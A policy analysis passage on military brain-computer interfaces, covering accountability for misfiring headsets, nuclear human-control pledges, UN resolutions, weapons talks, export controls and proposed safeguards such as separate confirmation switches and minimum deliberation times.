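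Anna Gielas, in a 2025 article for the Red Cross blog, thinks the decoder would make it hard for investigators to tell whether the death resulted from the soldier's intention, a faulty device or a flaw in the decoding. She suggests that a passive BCI could help by recording the soldier's stress and mental workload, which might show whether the act was deliberate, informed and voluntary.

Such a record would be weak evidence of intent, because a soldier can fire deliberately while stressed, and the decoder can falsely detect a command while the soldier is calm. The decoder's log would show that it had detected a command, but not whether the soldier intended one. Investigators would also need the raw brain recording and the exact version of the decoder, and a second decoder might produce a different result from the same recording.

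Using these records in court could raise another objection. In August 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, recommended that states prohibit the compulsory use of neurotechnology in the justice system, including tools that claim to decode intentions (Inside BCI, *UN Secretary-General recommends banning coercive use of neurotechnology in justice systems* (2026)). The recommendation is not binding and does not concern combat, but an army that made soldiers wear brain recorders and then prosecuted them with the data would come close to what Guterres wants to ban.

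Brain-computer interfaces might make it easier to hold commanders responsible. A commander can be guilty of some war crimes for failing to act when he or she knew, or should have known, that troops were about to commit them. Lubell and Al-Khateeb point out that a live feed from soldiers' brains would give commanders more warning and so more responsibility. If a commander could alter a soldier's behaviour by remote stimulation, the law might treat this like a direct order, and the soldier might be less to blame. With present technology, a more likely case is a commander who knows that a headset often misfires and sends soldiers out with it anyway.

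The state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it may owe compensation for the farmer's death even if no court can convict the soldier, the commander or the manufacturer. Castellanos-Jankiewicz therefore wants new rules that do not depend on proving one person's intent.

### Attacks on the headset

A military communications headset would usually be a lawful target. Lubell and Al-Khateeb imagine an enemy disabling hundreds of BCIs at once with an electromagnetic pulse or malicious code. If this could damage the wearers' brains, the attacker would have to consider the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. The attacker would also have to consider legally protected wearers, such as medical staff and wounded soldiers with implants.

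In an HSToday article on nuclear command, John Patrissi calls for international rules that treat the injection of false signals as a breach of "cognitive liberty and mental integrity". The rules already in force mainly protect people from injury, but a false signal could make an officer's headset send the wrong command without hurting the officer.

Implants would also complicate surrender. A soldier can put down a rifle but not an implant, which might keep sending images to headquarters or even direct a strike. Lubell and Al-Khateeb suggest an off switch and a way for the enemy to verify that the device has stopped transmitting. Otherwise, they warn, troops might stop trusting anyone who seemed to surrender. A removable headset would avoid most of this problem.

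### Pledges of human control over nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024 China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement does not define "human control", and neither country can check whether the other is complying. It also covers only the decision, not the warning and advice that come before it or the launch that follows.

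France and Britain promise more, with a stated policy of keeping humans in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". The Biden administration used similar words in its 2022 review of US nuclear policy.

In the United States, the defence authorisation act signed in December 2024 states that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision. Because this is a statute, a president cannot withdraw it alone. But it is a statement of policy that sets no penalty and does not define a positive human action. Congress did not pass a stricter bill, introduced in 2023, that would have barred federal funding for launches by autonomous systems without meaningful human control.

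The widest commitment is *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution that the UN General Assembly adopted on 1 December 2025. It also records the American, Chinese, French and British pledges. The Assembly demands continued "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, whether or not they use AI. It also urges nuclear powers to publish policies stating that these systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" to use nuclear weapons.

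General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, despite the word "demands". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations. The opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, notes that every nuclear weapons state either opposed the resolution or abstained. Britain, France and the United States had already made similar promises, so they may have objected more to outside rules on their nuclear forces than to human control.

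The resolution also put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. That October the UN announced an initiative on military uses of AI in general (ABC News, *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026)).

### Would "a human decides" still be true?

The table shows how each commitment would apply to two hypothetical people. The first is a launch officer with a reactive BCI, which sends the launch signal when the officer's brain responds to a matching code. The second is a presidential adviser who receives an AI recommendation through a BCI and repeats it as a personal judgement. The answers are interpretations of the published wording, since no government has said how its pledge would apply to a BCI. For the French and British pledge, the same two people are assumed to serve those governments.

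| Commitment | Launch officer | Adviser |
|---|---|---|
| US and China: human control over "the decision" | Met on paper, because the president decided | Met on paper, because the president still decides |
| France and Britain: human control and involvement in informing and executing decisions | Probably broken, because the officer does not act deliberately | Involvement is met, but control is doubtful |
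| US law: "positive human actions" in carrying out a decision | Probably broken, for the same reason | Not covered, because advice comes before the decision |
| General Assembly: human control and oversight of the whole system | Doubtful | Met on paper if someone oversees the AI |

The launch officer would come closer to meeting all four commitments with an active BCI that required a deliberate command and allowed time to cancel it. The adviser's case is harder to fix because a person is present at every stage. Lubell and Al-Khateeb warn that someone who receives AI data directly in the brain could be "technically in the loop" while only carrying out the AI's commands. An adviser who repeated a recommendation from a screen without checking it would also satisfy the same pledges.

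It would be worse still if the president's own headset sent a valid order after a false activation. No human would have decided anything, but the official record would show that a human had been in control.

The introduction to the General Assembly's resolution mentions some of these dangers, including automation bias and "shortened action and response windows". But the resolution's demands set no minimum time for a decision and include no test of whether a person has understood the advice.

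### The November 2026 weapons talks

When governments met in Geneva in November 2026 to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, they agreed to continue talks on autonomous weapons rather than negotiate a treaty, which Castellanos-Jankiewicz had wanted. Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports a commitment to develop regulations by 2028, weakened by Russian opposition. CNA (2026) adds that the United States also resisted, and that the agreement left open whether any future measures would be legally binding. According to another Lieber Institute article, the expert group that had done the preparatory work for over a decade did little more than restate existing law in its final report.

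Even a binding treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover BCIs. A drone that waits for a soldier's deliberate command is not autonomous in the usual sense, even if the soldier sends the command through a BCI. Koecke's reactive gun would be a harder case, because a person is connected to the weapon but makes no separate decision to fire. A BCI that only advised a nuclear commander might not count as a weapon. It would fit better into the broader talks on military AI, which have received more attention since 2023, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

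Mantellassi and Madziwa expect neurotechnology to complicate the debate over human control of weapons. They found in 2025 that disarmament forums had barely discussed the technology. One exception was a briefing that Switzerland organised for the UN Security Council in October 2024, where it came up briefly.

### Neurotechnology and export rules

Most international work on neurotechnology concerns ethics and human rights. In November 2025, UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, which guides governments but does not bind them. Mantellassi and Madziwa argue that armed forces should follow the principles emerging from this civilian work, and that soldiers' informed consent and ability to refuse are critical. Consent would matter even for a simple fatigue monitor, since a missile officer may find it hard to refuse a headset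 that a commander recommends.

Mantellassi and Madziwa consider export controls the most urgent legal tool. Companies already sell neurotechnology, and both armed forces and criminals could adapt it. But "neurotechnology" covers everything from hospital scanners to headbands, so governments would have to specify which devices or components the controls cover. Overly broad controls could keep medical devices from patients.

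Koecke cites the US Commerce Department's October 2021 request for public comments on export controls for BCIs. Four years later, Mantellassi and Madziwa still described the US effort as preliminary. They also mention work in the European Union on controls specific to neurotechnology. The American restrictions on China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences, announced in December 2021, target particular buyers rather than BCIs as such.

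Export controls would do little to limit the use of brain-computer interfaces in nuclear command. They might slow a rival's access to headsets, but they would not stop a government from putting domestically made ones in its own launch centres.

Mantellassi and Madziwa think a new treaty on neurotechnology would be premature. They point out that the biological and chemical weapons conventions already cover some ways of attacking the brain, such as toxic agents. Those conventions would not apply to an ordinary EEG headset that sends commands.

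### Four possible remedies

The table compares four ways to reduce the risks. The first two concern BCIs directly, while the other two would change how leaders make nuclear decisions, whether or not they use BCIs.

| Remedy | If a false activation sends an order | If an adviser trusts bad machine advice | If the leader has too little time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep BCIs out of nuclear orders and advice | Prevents it | Removes the BCI, but a screen can still mislead | No effect |
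| Require confirmation on a separate control | Stops most such orders | No effect | Costs a few seconds |
| Set a minimum deliberation time | Someone may notice the mistake | Helps if people use the time to check | Helps only if the deadline allows it |
| End launch on warning | No direct effect | Allows more time to check | Removes most of the pressure |

Patrissi recommends securing BCIs before they enter nuclear command rather than excluding them. Gielas comes closer to exclusion. She reports the objection that a worldwide ban on military BCIs would hold back medical research, and considers narrower bans instead. Her model is the 1995 protocol on laser weapons, which banned lasers designed to blind people but not other military lasers. States could similarly ban surgical implants for soldiers or the use of BCIs to control weapons directly.

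A ban on implants would miss much of the danger, because a cap worn on the head can also fire a weapon in response to an automatic brain signal. A ban on direct control would stop headsets from operating the launch switches but would still let an adviser receive AI recommendations through one. A nuclear power could prevent this by banning BCIs for both orders and advice, while still allowing fatigue monitors that aren't connected to the launch system.

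A country would benefit from keeping headsets out of its own command posts even without a rival's agreement or any way to inspect the rival's posts. False activations in its own headsets would endanger it whatever the rival did, and leaving the headsets out would slow its decisions by only a second or two.

Afina proposed fail-safes for military neurotechnology in 2019. Afina also wants people to decide in advance where and how far they can trust the technology, and designers to consider the law from the start. A fail-safe for nuclear orders could require a conscious confirmation, such as a spoken phrase or a physical switch.

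The confirmation should not go through the same BCI, because a change in the officer's brain signal that caused one false activation could cause a second. A separate switch would avoid this, though after hundreds of drills an officer might start confirming out of habit.

**Setting a minimum deliberation time.** Moran Cerf's proposal to change launch procedures so that a president need not decide immediately is close to this idea. A rule might say that no order is valid until a set number of minutes after the president's briefing. If *M* is that minimum and *D* is the decision time available, the president can obey the rule and still launch the silo missiles only when

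*M* ≤ *D*.

Bruce Blair's timetable gives the president seven minutes, so a five-minute minimum would fit. In the example of missiles fired from a submarine near the coast, *D* was minus five minutes, and any minimum would mean accepting the loss of some missiles. An enemy that knew the rule might also try to attack within the waiting period.

A president could also let five minutes pass without learning anything. A better rule might require certain steps, such as radar confirmation and the views of two advisers who had looked at the evidence separately. But this could stop a president from responding if an attack destroyed the radars or cut off the advisers.

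Blair proposed ending launch on warning, while Chambers and colleagues oppose ending it because they think the option deters an attack on the silos. If leaders could wait for hours, they would have little reason to accept a BCI's errors to save a second. But if the BCI held the launch codes, a false activation could still send an order when there was no warning of an attack.
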